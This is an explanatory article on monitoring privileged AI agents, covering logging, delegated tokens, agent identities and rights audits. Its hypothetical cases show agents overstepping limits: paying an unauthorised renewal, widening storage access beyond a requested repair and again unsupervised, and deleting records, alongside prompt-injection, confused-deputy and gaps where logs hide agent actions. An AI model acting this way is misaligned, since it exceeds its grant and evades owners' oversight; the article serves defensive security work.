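# Monitoring privileged AI agents: access rights, attribution, and supervised versus autonomous tool use

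## Privileged accounts, AI agents and what security logs were built to show

A privileged AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can read sensitive data, change the systems a business runs on or alter what other accounts may do. Monitoring such agents means auditing their access rights, tracing suspicious access back to the people and software behind it, and determining whether a person decided on a given action or the agent took it on its own. Security teams have long done much of this work for human administrators and ordinary software. They designed their accounts, access reviews and logs for those two kinds of user, and an agent only partly resembles either.

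### Privileged accounts and how organisations watch them

An account is the identity a person or program uses to access a computer system, and the system assigns rights to it. Most company accounts can only do things like read mail, open shared files or enter figures into one application. A few can create other accounts, change security settings or switch off logging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies follow and many companies borrow from. NIST's glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised "(and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. Trust matters because the system carries out an administrator's commands without checking the reasons for them. Once the organisation has chosen the person and granted the rights, it relies on watching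 what happens.

Programs as well as people can hold privileged accounts. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a draft guide that NIST has since archived, lists several kinds of privileged account: administrator accounts for single machines and for whole networks, emergency accounts, accounts for managing applications, and service accounts. A service account belongs to a program. A nightly backup program, for example, has to read every disk, and it logs in under its own account to do so.

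Much of the monitoring happens before anyone opens a log. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government vets cloud services, republishes NIST's controls, and its *Access Control (AC)* sets out the routine for managing accounts. Each account has a manager, and someone approves its creation. The manager is told when a user leaves or changes jobs. At fixed intervals, the organisation checks its accounts against its own rules, which most firms call an access review. It also monitors who receives privileged roles and removes those roles when they are no longer appropriate. Shared accounts are allowed only under stated conditions, because the log shows the same account name whichever person used it.

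Under a related NIST requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Accounts*, administrators must use an ordinary account for ordinary work. An engineer may therefore have two logins. When the privileged one appears in a record, an investigator can reasonably assume that its owner meant to do administrative work.

Then come the logs themselves. NIST's controls require systems to log every use of a privileged function, and the rationale in myctrl.tools' *Least Privilege*, a reference page on that control, is the detection of misuse, whether by authorised staff (on purpose or by accident) or by outsiders who have taken over an account. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists what each record must establish:

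- the type of event
- when it occurred
- where it occurred
- its source
- its outcome
- the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved

Organisations can add their own log fields. They can also record whole sessions, so a reviewer can replay what an administrator typed and saw, and combine records from many systems. They usually combine them in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store that collects logs from servers, databases and applications, orders them by time and raises alerts. FedRAMP requires central review only in Class D, the fullest of the baselines it marks, so a smaller service may well keep its logs in several places.

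The list of six does not include purpose. For a long time this caused investigators little trouble, because they could find the reason for an action elsewhere. If the record showed a person's name, they could ask her. If it showed a service account, they could read the program's code, in which a developer had written every step in advance.

### Agents, harnesses, tool calls and tokens

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. The language model in such a system only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. OpenAI's guide for heads of security, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), describes the harness as the software layer connecting a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

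The harness works in a loop. It sends the model a person's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools, for instance to run a particular database query. The harness carries out the call, refuses it, or stops to ask a person. It then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the model returns a final answer. A task that a person can state in one sentence may take dozens of tool calls. The harness can run on an employee's laptop or on a provider's servers, and OpenAI cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

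The agent needs a credential to reach a database or a file store. This is commonly an access token, a piece of data that an identity service issues and a program presents in place of a password. A token typically limits what its holder may do and for how long. OpenAI advises firms to issue short-lived tokens, each valid for one task and one receiving system, and to avoid long-lived or shared passwords and keys. A token may identify the user, the agent or both, depending on the choice between impersonation and delegation.

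OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything odd, and either proceeds or takes it to a superior. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules quickly and consistently, and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among tools, and continue when information is incomplete.

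The employee, the software and the agent all handle a routine invoice with the same result. They differ when the firm's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee recognises a new commitment and escalates. The software stops because nobody wrote a rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and attempt the payment. The vendor and amount may both be within the permitted limits, so each check passes even though nobody at the company authorised a new contract. OpenAI concludes that a valid credential gives access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. In this hypothetical example, the employee's sense of her role and the program's rigidity were both acting as controls, although neither appeared in any list of permissions.

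### Which assumptions an agent breaks

NIST's controls treat a running program as an extension of the person who started it. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* requires identifying each user uniquely and associating that identity with the processes acting on the user's behalf. The control on non-repudiation, which is meant to prevent people from later denying their actions, requires irrefutable evidence that an individual "(or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed the action. This is harmless for a text editor or a database client, because the program does what the user types. An agent, however, makes a series of choices between the person's instruction and the effect. Her login then proves that either she or something running under her name performed the action, a distinction that didn't matter for most purposes before agents.

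Giving the agent its own account removes this ambiguity, but the log can still fail to show who is directing the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, was released on 1 May, according to CISA (2026). It describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The log attributes every action to a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, so the attack is detected late. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: a party with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for it. The pattern is much older than language models, and there is little reason to think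 agents would be immune to it.

Service accounts raise a different problem. Investigators could trust a service account's record because the program behind it followed a fixed path. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions because of randomness in the model's output, differences in the text it has in view, or changing inputs from its surroundings. Investigators can no longer read the code to learn what the agent will do or why it took a past action. Monitoring for atypical use also becomes less reliable, because it depends on a pattern of normal behaviour. It is less clear how large this effect is, since the agencies give no figures and an agent with two tools and one narrow job will probably vary far less than one free to act across a company's systems.

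One instruction to an agent can also set off secondary tasks, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of the work. The resulting actions are recorded in the logs of several systems, each of which holds only a fragment. Some tools run outside the boundary that the security team monitors. Where logging is thorough, the agencies see long, repetitive records that build up faster than people can follow, and reviewers struggle to extract anything useful from them.

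All of this makes it a much bigger problem that logs omit the reason for an action. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how the company governs its own coding agent, observes that traditional security logs mostly cover what happened (a process started, a file changed, a program attempted a network connection) and leave defenders to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted. OpenAI has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells both the agent and the more detailed logs it recommends. But NIST's list of six required items, drawn up for systems in general, also supports the diagnosis. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine makes the same point about permissions, noting that an agent can operate with valid rights while behaving outside its intended purpose.

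AI agents are only a partial break from earlier practice. Scheduled programs have long changed production systems at night with nobody watching. The six agencies say AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, so they want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, though they concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over. Account managers, access reviews and central logs remain useful. But when an agent acts, investigators can no longer fall back on a person who remembers her reasons or a script in which somebody wrote them down.

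### The billing export

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose Dana is an engineer at a company whose billing system exports a file of charges every night. One morning, after the export has failed, she asks the company's operations agent to find out why and fix it. The agent makes five tool calls.

| Tool call | System | Right it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the job log | Job scheduler | Read operational logs |
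| Queries the customer database | Customer database | Read customer records |
| Edits the export script | Script store | Change production code |
| Widens a storage access rule | File storage | Change who can reach stored files |
| Reruns the job | Job scheduler | Start production jobs |

Dana typed one sentence, and the agent used four systems, read personal data, and changed who can access a set of files. Changing access is a privileged function by any definition. The next night, a scheduled run of the agent widened the storage rule again with nobody present.

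Suppose the storage system logs every standard detail of each change to the rule: the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of the account. If the agent used the same account for both changes, the two entries may differ in little more than the time. Yet an engineer who had asked for a repair was at her desk when the agent made the first change, and nobody was present for the second.

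The call succeeded, so the account technically had the right to change that rule, but that right may not have been granted properly. Somebody may have granted it months earlier for another job, or granted a broad role that happened to include it. Permission to repair an export also doesn't obviously include permission to open a file store to more accounts, just as permission to pay invoices doesn't cover a new contract. The six agencies would probably object to giving an agent this job at all, because it involves customer records and access rules, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI accepts more ambitious work if an independent check comes before consequential actions such as changing records.

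Attribution requires knowing who and what caused an access right to be used. Bengio and colleagues call for agents whose actions people can trace afterwards to a particular agent, the party it acted for and the authority it held. On the first day, the chain of causes starts with Dana's request and runs through the model and the harness to the storage tool. Something the agent read along the way may also have influenced what it did. A line in the job log or a field in a customer record can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. On the second night, the chain starts with a schedule, which Dana, a colleague or someone who has since left the company may have created.

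The storage log has no field to show whether a person decided on the change. Dana asked for a fix, which is not the same as asking for wider access to storage. The harness may have shown her the proposed rule and waited for her to allow it, in which case she supervised that call. Or it may have let the call through because of her original request, in which case the call was autonomous even though she was at her desk. The harness may record this difference in a decision source field, which identifies what allowed each call to run.

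## Whose identity an agent acts under

When a request reaches the storage system, the credential attached to it is usually the only evidence of who sent it. The system checks that credential's rights, makes the change and records the associated identity in its log. The credential a company chooses for its agent therefore determines much of what a later investigation can find.

There are five common arrangements. Suppose the operations agent is named `ops-agent`. For each arrangement, the table gives the identity the storage log would record for the change that resulted from Dana's request and for the change the following night, when the agent ran on a schedule.

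| Arrangement | What the agent presents | Logged after Dana's request | Logged after the scheduled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own credentials | Dana's token or login session | Dana | Whoever's credential the schedule uses |
| Shared service account | The account's key | `ops-automation` | `ops-automation` |
| Delegated token | A token naming Dana and the agent | Dana and `ops-agent`, if the system logs both | The same, if the agent can still get tokens for Dana |
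| Agent identity | The agent's own token | `ops-agent` | `ops-agent` |
| User account made for the agent | A token for that account | A user called Ops Agent | A user called Ops Agent |

### What each arrangement puts in the log

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's login. For example, an agent running on Dana's laptop finds her access token and sends it to the storage system, which cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. This is impersonation, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines as one principal receiving all the rights that another has within some context and being indistinguishable from it in that context. Impersonation can still be limited, for example by a token that expires after a minute or works only once. The server that issued the token may have a record of who requested it, but the storage system might not.

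Impersonation can also happen in a company that has tried to avoid it. Some agents operate a browser or a desktop by reading the screen and clicking, and they work inside whatever session the user has open. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, points out that such agents bypass the authorisation checks companies place on their programming interfaces. Whenever the agent works through Dana's browser, the log will contain her name, however careful the company is with tokens elsewhere.

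With a shared service account, the storage log records the identity as `ops-automation` on both days. It doesn't identify Dana, and if the company's other agents use the same account, it doesn't identify `ops-agent` either. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists this among the practices to avoid. An investigator who has only the storage log must consider every person and schedule able to start any of those agents.

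Under delegation, the agent presents a token that identifies Dana as the person it acts for and itself as the party acting, so the storage system can log the two separately.

If the agent has its own identity, the log shows `ops-agent` both times. This separates the agent from the staff, but the log no longer shows Dana's part, which has to come from the harness. The software also needs a way to prove that it is `ops-agent`. Many agents today have only a client ID, a label that software can get by registering itself with a server. South considers this far too weak, because open registration lets anyone create clients that have no link to an accountable developer or organisation. SPIFFE, an identity standard for running programs, is stronger. The infrastructure issues each program a short-lived identity document that others can verify cryptographically, and replaces it automatically. But this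 depends on controlling the machines the program runs on, and an outside company that receives a request from `ops-agent` can't see those machines and has no particular reason to trust them.

Finally, some software supports only user accounts. A mailbox belongs to a user, for example, so a company that wants its agent to send and receive mail may create a user account for it. The agent's log entries then have the same form as Dana's, and a reader who doesn't recognise the name Ops Agent could easily mistake it for a colleague.

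### Token exchange, step by step

Web services commonly rely on OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without holding the person's password. RFC 8693 (Jones et al., January 2020) adds a way to trade one token for another through an authorization server, the server that issues tokens. Suppose Dana has signed in and the harness holds a token for her.

1. The harness sends the authorization server Dana's token (the *subject token*) and the agent's own token (the *actor token*). It can also state where it wants to use the new token and for what, in this case the file storage and the right to change access rules.
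2. The server checks that both tokens are valid. It normally also requires the harness to prove its own identity.
3. The server decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can help here, because it may contain a `may_act` claim identifying a party that she or the company has authorised. (A claim is a labelled statement inside a token.)
4. The server issues a new token. It should tell the harness how long the token lasts, and it must list the rights granted if they differ from those requested.
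5. The harness presents the new token to the storage system.

Decoded, the main claims of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "exp": 1791363600,
  "scope": "rules.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ops-agent"
  }
}
```

The `aud` claim identifies the system the token is for, `exp` gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and `scope` lists the rights it carries. The outer `sub` (subject) claim identifies Dana, on whose behalf the agent is acting. The `act` (actor) claim contains its own `sub`, which identifies the agent.

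If the harness leaves out the actor token in step 1, delegation is impossible. The server can still issue a token with Dana in `sub`, but it will have no `act` claim. Jones and colleagues use this kind of exchange as their example of impersonation. The actor token is optional in the request, and the resulting token works equally well without it, so a developer who omits it will see no sign of the omission when the agent runs.

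Now suppose `ops-agent` passes the storage work to a second, more specialised agent. The specialist takes the token it has received back to the authorization server and exchanges it for another:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "exp": 1791363600,
  "scope": "rules.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "ops-agent"
    }
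  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Here `storage-agent` is changing the rule. It took over from `ops-agent`, and both act under Dana's authority. An investigator can read the whole chain from one token, but the specification requires the storage system to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company has just learned that an attacker controls `ops-agent`, a storage system that follows the specification can't reject the request on the grounds that `ops-agent` appears earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to refuse the token exchange while `ops-agent` is still the current actor.

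The scheduled run is harder to handle because Dana isn't there to sign in. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will not usually produce a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new tokens, but they allow one for cases where the user has no active session. The agent could use it to obtain a token at two in the morning with Dana in `sub` and itself in `act`. Both claims would be correct, but they would show only that the agent used Dana's authority, not whether she knew about this change or had decided on it.

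### What the standard leaves to the implementer

Jones and colleagues specify only the request, the response and a few token claims. The authorization server's policy determines whether it issues a token containing both identities. Each organisation decides the format and security properties of its tokens, and who trusts whom. A server may accept requests from clients that haven't identified themselves, although Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

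Revocation is another gap. An exchange normally leaves the original tokens valid and doesn't tightly link the new token to them. If an administrator revokes Dana's token at noon, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to extend the revocation to it. South calls this problem critical and largely unsolved, and suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations, which would at least limit how much an agent can do before its access ends.

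The specification also has no rule about logging. A storage system can validate the first token above, write "dana@example.com" in its log and discard the `act` claim. The log then looks as it would under impersonation, even though the token recorded delegation. Older systems that can't read such tokens cause a similar loss. South recommends placing a gateway in front of them that accepts the full token and swaps it for the simple key the old system expects. The gateway can log both Dana and `ops-agent`, but the system behind it will log only the key.

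Even when a system keeps the `act` claim, the claim doesn't show what kind of party the actor is. In the specification's own example the actor is `admin@example.com`, which looks like a human administrator. Implementers also differ on which claim holds which identity. AWS describes a custom set-up on Cognito, its login service, that puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a separate `onBehalfOf` claim, whereas RFC 8693 puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. If a company ran both designs and its central log collected only `sub`, Dana's request would appear under her name in one system and under the agent's in the other.

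The token also has only one subject. South notes that agents increasingly work for teams, on shared code or in group chats where members have different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports this. If Dana asks for the repair and a colleague adds in the same chat that the auditors need access to the files, it isn't obvious whose name belongs in `sub`.

### The IETF drafts on agent authentication

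The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, is now working on documents specifically about agents. These are still Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

The most advanced work is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. It describes how to apply OAuth to agents together with the output of WIMSE, an IETF working group on how running programs prove their identity to one another. It defines no new protocol, but it identifies gaps for later standards to fill.

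WIMSE discussed the proposal on 3 June 2026. The minutes (IETF, 2026) record support for it, but one participant, Yaron Sheffer, complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts would work together, especially for authorisation. Another wanted to be sure that it covered chains of several agents. In July the IETF's meeting agenda still listed the draft as proposed work that the group had not adopted. By 9 September the group had adopted it, and a working-group document named `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' individual draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the text a standard. The last individual version was intended only for informational status.

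McGuinness (2026) addresses the inconsistencies in tokens more directly in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft of 30 April. He argues that existing specifications supply useful parts, notably the `act` claim, but no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. Organisations therefore use proprietary conventions. In his scheme, `client_id` identifies the registered software, `sub` the principal who authorises the action, and `act.sub` the actor who carries it out. Another field, `sub_profile`, classifies the actor, which would let someone reading the logs tell an agent from an administrator. Ni and Liu (2026) propose independent identities and credentials for agents within the WIMSE framework, in a February draft that expires on 1 September.

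As of October 2026, there is a published standard for a token that identifies both parties, but only drafts on how to use it consistently for agents. Commercial products already use their own designs.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. In Entra, people have user accounts, and an ordinary program has an application registration, which defines it, and a service principal, which is its account inside one organisation's directory. Microsoft modelled its agent objects on these types.

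| Agent object | Ordinary counterpart | Audit event when someone creates it | `agentType` value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | Application registration | Add application | `agenticApp` |
| Agent identity | Service principal | Add service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
| Agent's user account | User | Add user | `agentIDuser` |

The blueprint is a template from which a company can create many agent identities. Each identity belongs to one agent, such as `ops-agent`. The agent's user account is an additional object that lets the agent act as a user.

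Microsoft logs agent activity under the type of identity it originates from, so the events have ordinary names such as "Add user". An existing alert for new user accounts should therefore still go off when someone creates an account for an agent, but a list of new staff drawn from "Add user" events will also include agents.

The `agentType` field shows whether an agent was involved in an operation. It appears with the identities that initiated the operation, performed it or were its target, and any value other than `notAgentic` indicates an agent. The `blueprintId` field links an agent identity to its template. If `ops-agent` misbehaves, a search for its `blueprintId` will find events involving other agents created from the same template.

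There is a catch for teams that collect these records through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface. A query returns the value `agentIDuser` only if it contains a particular header. A monitoring script without the header therefore misses the marker for the agents that look most like people. (The same applies to `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal`, the value for the service principal that represents a blueprint.)

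According to Microsoft's FAQ on Agent ID, however, audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types by default. Microsoft advises administrators to take the object ID from a log entry and look up what kind of object it is. The FAQ doesn't mention `agentType`. It may predate the new field, or "by default" may refer to the event names and categories, which aren't specific to agents. A security team would be wise to create a test agent and check what its own logs contain. The separate activity logs for Microsoft Graph record agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users, so a team has to match them with sign-in records to identify the agents.

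Agents sign in to Entra in two ways. In the on-behalf-of flow, the agent uses permissions that a user has delegated to it, as it would when Dana asks for the repair. In the autonomous flow, it uses the application's own permissions without a user taking part, which would suit the scheduled run. Agent sign-ins may therefore appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, and administrators can find them by filtering on the "Is Agent" field.

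These two flows don't correspond to supervised and autonomous calls. A user-delegated sign-in can belong to the agent's own user account, with no person involved. Even when the user is Dana, the sign-in shows that the agent had her permissions but doesn't show whether she saw the new storage rule before it took effect. Entra's record of the sign-in is also separate from the file store's record of the change, so someone has to join the two.

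If the company deletes `ops-agent` or its blueprint, any user account attached to the agent stays in the directory. The account can no longer authenticate, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

### The dispute over separate identities

AWS recommends keeping agent and human identities strictly separate. Each type of agent gets its own role (a set of rights that a program takes on when it runs), with a name such as `agent-role-ops` and a tag marking it as an agent. Organisation-wide rules stop anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for a person. When an agent works for a user, it sends the user's token to AWS's identity service, which checks it and returns a token for the agent that includes the user's identity as a claim. The agent makes its calls with that token, without taking on the user's credentials. South similarly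 calls for delegation to replace impersonation, because nobody is clearly accountable when logs mix agents with their users.

These sources are somewhat less independent of each other than they appear. Jeff Lombardo, an AWS employee, co-wrote the IETF draft and contributed to South's paper, and AWS sells the identity service that its own guidance recommends. Their shared complaint about logs is still sound, because it follows directly from the definition of impersonation.

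Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, chose the opposite design. Their system lets scientists use AI coding agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. When a scientist signs in with a university login, the platform creates a private working environment and a new token for the job scheduler, the software that allocates the machines. Every process in that environment, including the agents, runs under the scientist's own user ID and carries that token. The platform uses no service account, and the agent has no privilege that the scientist lacks. The scheduler therefore treats the agent's jobs as the scientist's, and the audit trail records them that way.

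The designers had good reasons to run agents under the user's identity. A shared facility gives computing time to named people and projects, so every job must count against someone's allocation. The facility already has ways to identify, limit and audit users, and the design applies these controls to agents without changing the scheduler or the workflow software. In one case study, a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's black-hole images, two runs failed because some software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, and each carried the user's scheduler identity.

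That is fair evidence that the jobs remained attributable to a user, but it doesn't show that anybody could later separate the agent's jobs from those the user submitted by hand, and Thareja and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their platform always keeps usage figures such as the duration of tool calls, but it stores the content of those calls, including shell commands, only for users who have opted in. For other users, an investigator might have to infer the agent's part in a job from timing. The system's users so far have mostly been its own developers and collaborators who already knew the software, and they are unlikely to have tested this seriously.

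At Dana's company, the two designs fail in different ways. If the agent runs as the person using it, it can't do anything that person isn't allowed to do. A trainee who asks it to open the file store is refused, because the agent then has only the trainee's rights. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. But Dana is an engineer with wide access, and the agent would have all of her rights for a job that needs only five. Everything it did would also be recorded under her name. If the widened rule exposed customer data, she would struggle to show that she hadn't made the change herself, and an engineer who had made such a change could falsely blame the agent.

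An agent with its own identity can have exactly the rights the export needs, and the company can switch it off without locking Dana out. But unless something also checks the user, the agent may use those rights for anyone who asks, including the trainee. The separation in the log is also fragile. AWS says its agent tags appear mainly in records of administrative calls, so investigators must rely primarily on the naming convention, which works only if everyone follows it. When an agent reaches its tools through AWS's gateway, the gateway uses its own role, and the target system may log that role instead of the agent's.

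A delegated token should satisfy both camps. Dana stays in `sub`, so a facility can still charge the job to her, and `act` identifies the agent for the investigator. A receiving system could also require both Dana and the agent to have the necessary right, although working out the resulting effective rights is a separate task. The main obstacle is the amount of work involved, because every system along the route has to accept the token, read both claims and log them, and Thareja and colleagues had committed to leaving their underlying software unchanged.

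Running agents as the user is defensible at a research facility where each user has a modest allocation and is responsible for whatever runs under it, provided that the harness keeps its own record of what the agent did. It is a poor choice for a privileged agent in a company, because administrators' accounts have the widest rights and are the ones for which an investigator most needs to know whether a person or a program acted. Such a company should use delegated tokens for work someone has requested and a narrow agent identity for scheduled runs, with the schedule's owner on record. Dana's name would then appear in the log for the first change to the storage rule, but not for the second unless she owns the schedule.

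## Auditing the access rights an agent holds

To learn what an agent could do beyond the actions in its logs, a company has to audit its access rights, preferably before anything goes wrong. The auditor lists the company's agents and their owners, then the credentials and tools each agent can use, and works out what the agent can actually do in a given request. The auditor then compares the rights the agent holds with the rights it has used and checks whether any of them are dangerous together. Finally, the owner renews, narrows or revokes each right. Administrators already do most of this for human and service accounts. It is harder for an agent because its rights can depend on who is asking, and its needs depend on tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

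### Agents, owners, credentials and tools

OpenAI advises companies to list pilot agents as well as those in production, and to record each one's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The identity service's list of accounts is a reasonable starting point, but it won't show agents that work inside an employee's login. An agent whose owner has left is already a problem, because nobody can say whether it still needs its rights. At Dana's company, the entry for `ops-agent` might list the head of operations as the owner and repairing failed overnight jobs as the purpose. The auditor can then judge every right against that purpose.

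Credentials are harder to count because the agent doesn't hold all of them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls, often with its own key to a database or service. The agent may never see that key, but it can still use the access the key gives the server's tools, so the key belongs in the audit.

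An auditor can't reliably tell what a tool can do from its name. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications from one online marketplace for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 applications and system functions, such as starting another program, in 1,237. These counts don't show excessive rights, since a tool that fetches web pages must use the network. But MCP servers often run directly on the user's machine with little isolation, so a tool that can start programs may be able to do nearly anything its user can.

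Software can draft part of the tool list. *AgentBound* (2025) compared automatically generated capability lists with human-written ones for 48 MCP servers, covering 17 capabilities for each. The lists agreed on 787 of 816 entries but matched completely for only 28 servers, so a person still has to check the generated lists, at least for tools that reach anything sensitive.

Some companies also use instruction files to tell an agent what it must not do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The model may well obey a rule against changing storage access, but if it doesn't, the change goes through when there is no such control. The auditor should therefore still list changing storage access among the agent's rights.

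### Effective rights

We write A for the agent's rights, U for the user's and T for the token's. A includes everything the agent can do through any of its credentials or tools. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools.

Under delegation, a request should succeed only if the agent, the user and the token all have the right it needs. The effective rights E are the intersection of the three sets:

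E = A ∩ U ∩ T

On a shared account, the receiving system checks only the account:

E = A, whoever asks

Suppose `ops-agent` holds 40 permissions and Dana holds 25, with 18 on both lists, and the token adds no limit of its own.

| What the auditor wants to know | Calculation | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do for Dana under delegation | Overlap of 40 and 25 | 18 |
| What it can do for her on a shared account | All the agent's rights | 40 |
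| Rights Dana lacks but can use through the shared account | 40 − 18 | 22 |
| Dana's rights that the agent can't use for her | 25 − 18 | 7 |

Dana could use one of the 22 without intending anything improper, because she states a goal and the agent chooses the steps. If the export failed because a disk was full, and the 22 include deleting old customer records, the agent could free space by deleting records that Dana isn't allowed to delete.

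Delegation limits the agent to 18 only if the receiving system checks both Dana's rights and the agent's. A storage system that checks only Dana's rights will allow 25, and one that checks only the agent's will allow 40. An auditor can test this by having the agent attempt, on Dana's behalf, one action that only Dana may take and another that only the agent may take. The system should refuse both.

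Even correct delegation wouldn't have prevented the change to the storage rule if both Dana and the agent had the right to make it, but a narrower token could have. If the token had carried only the rights to read operational logs and start production jobs, E would have shrunk to 2, assuming both rights were among the 18. The agent would then have had to request more rights before querying the customer database or editing the export script.

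The scheduled run has no user whose rights could limit the agent's. If it runs under the agent's own identity, its effective rights are A ∩ T, which here means all 40. The unsupervised run then has more than twice the rights of the one Dana started, unless the company gives scheduled runs a narrower identity.

Many tool servers work like shared accounts, although nobody intended them to. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each one authorised the particular caller before running a sensitive operation. They traced the paths through the code and ran selected calls to test whether an earlier authorisation still worked. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or stored it and reused it for later calls. Once one user has authorised such a server, a colleague's agent that can reach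 it may act with that user's access, and the database behind it receives only the server's credential.

That percentage probably overstates the practical danger, since a server that only one person's agent can reach can't mistake one caller for another. But the problem also occurs in widely used software. Huang and colleagues found that eight of 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

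OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, classes failures of this kind as Identity and Privilege Abuse, numbered ASI03 in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. The Nexus Guard, in *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, summarises the category as covering agents that inherit authority from people or other services. For example, a privileged agent may share its full credentials with a less privileged one. The weaker agent can then do everything the stronger one can, although no administrator has granted it that access.

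PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends the same short-lived, single-task credentials as OpenAI does, with a separate authorisation for each action. The advice is sensible, though PointGuard sells products that provide these controls. An auditor can label findings with ASI03, but it is a category of failure and doesn't define how much access is too much.

### Granted, used and needed rights

If `ops-agent` used 9 of its 40 permissions in the past 90 days, the other 31 are candidates for removal, though some may still be necessary. The right to restore a database from backup can go unused for two years, but if an auditor removes it, the agent will be unable to restore the database after a failure. A job that runs at the end of the financial year can also fall outside a 90-day window. The owner should identify which of the 31 permissions the agent would need in an emergency. The company can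 remove these from the agent's permanent rights and grant them for a limited time on request.

Large gaps between granted and used rights are common, and they predate AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 2023 figure from Microsoft's analysis of several cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. The figure doesn't concern agents, and Microsoft sells products for managing permissions, so it benefits if customers worry about unused ones. The same paper cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build, test or release code) had more rights than they needed.

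The percentage of permissions an agent uses doesn't show how dangerous the unused ones are, because it counts the right to read a log the same as the right to create administrators. An agent that uses 9 of its 40 permissions is well above the 1% figure, but the other 31 could still include dangerous rights. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) has a more useful count for serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only when something calls them. It found that 18.8% held unnecessary rights that would let them gain more rights.

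An analyst can work out what access programs like these need and compare that with their permissions, but an agent's code doesn't determine what access the agent needs. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), companies typically deal with this by giving an agent a fixed set of rights when they configure it, broad enough to cover anything its role might require.

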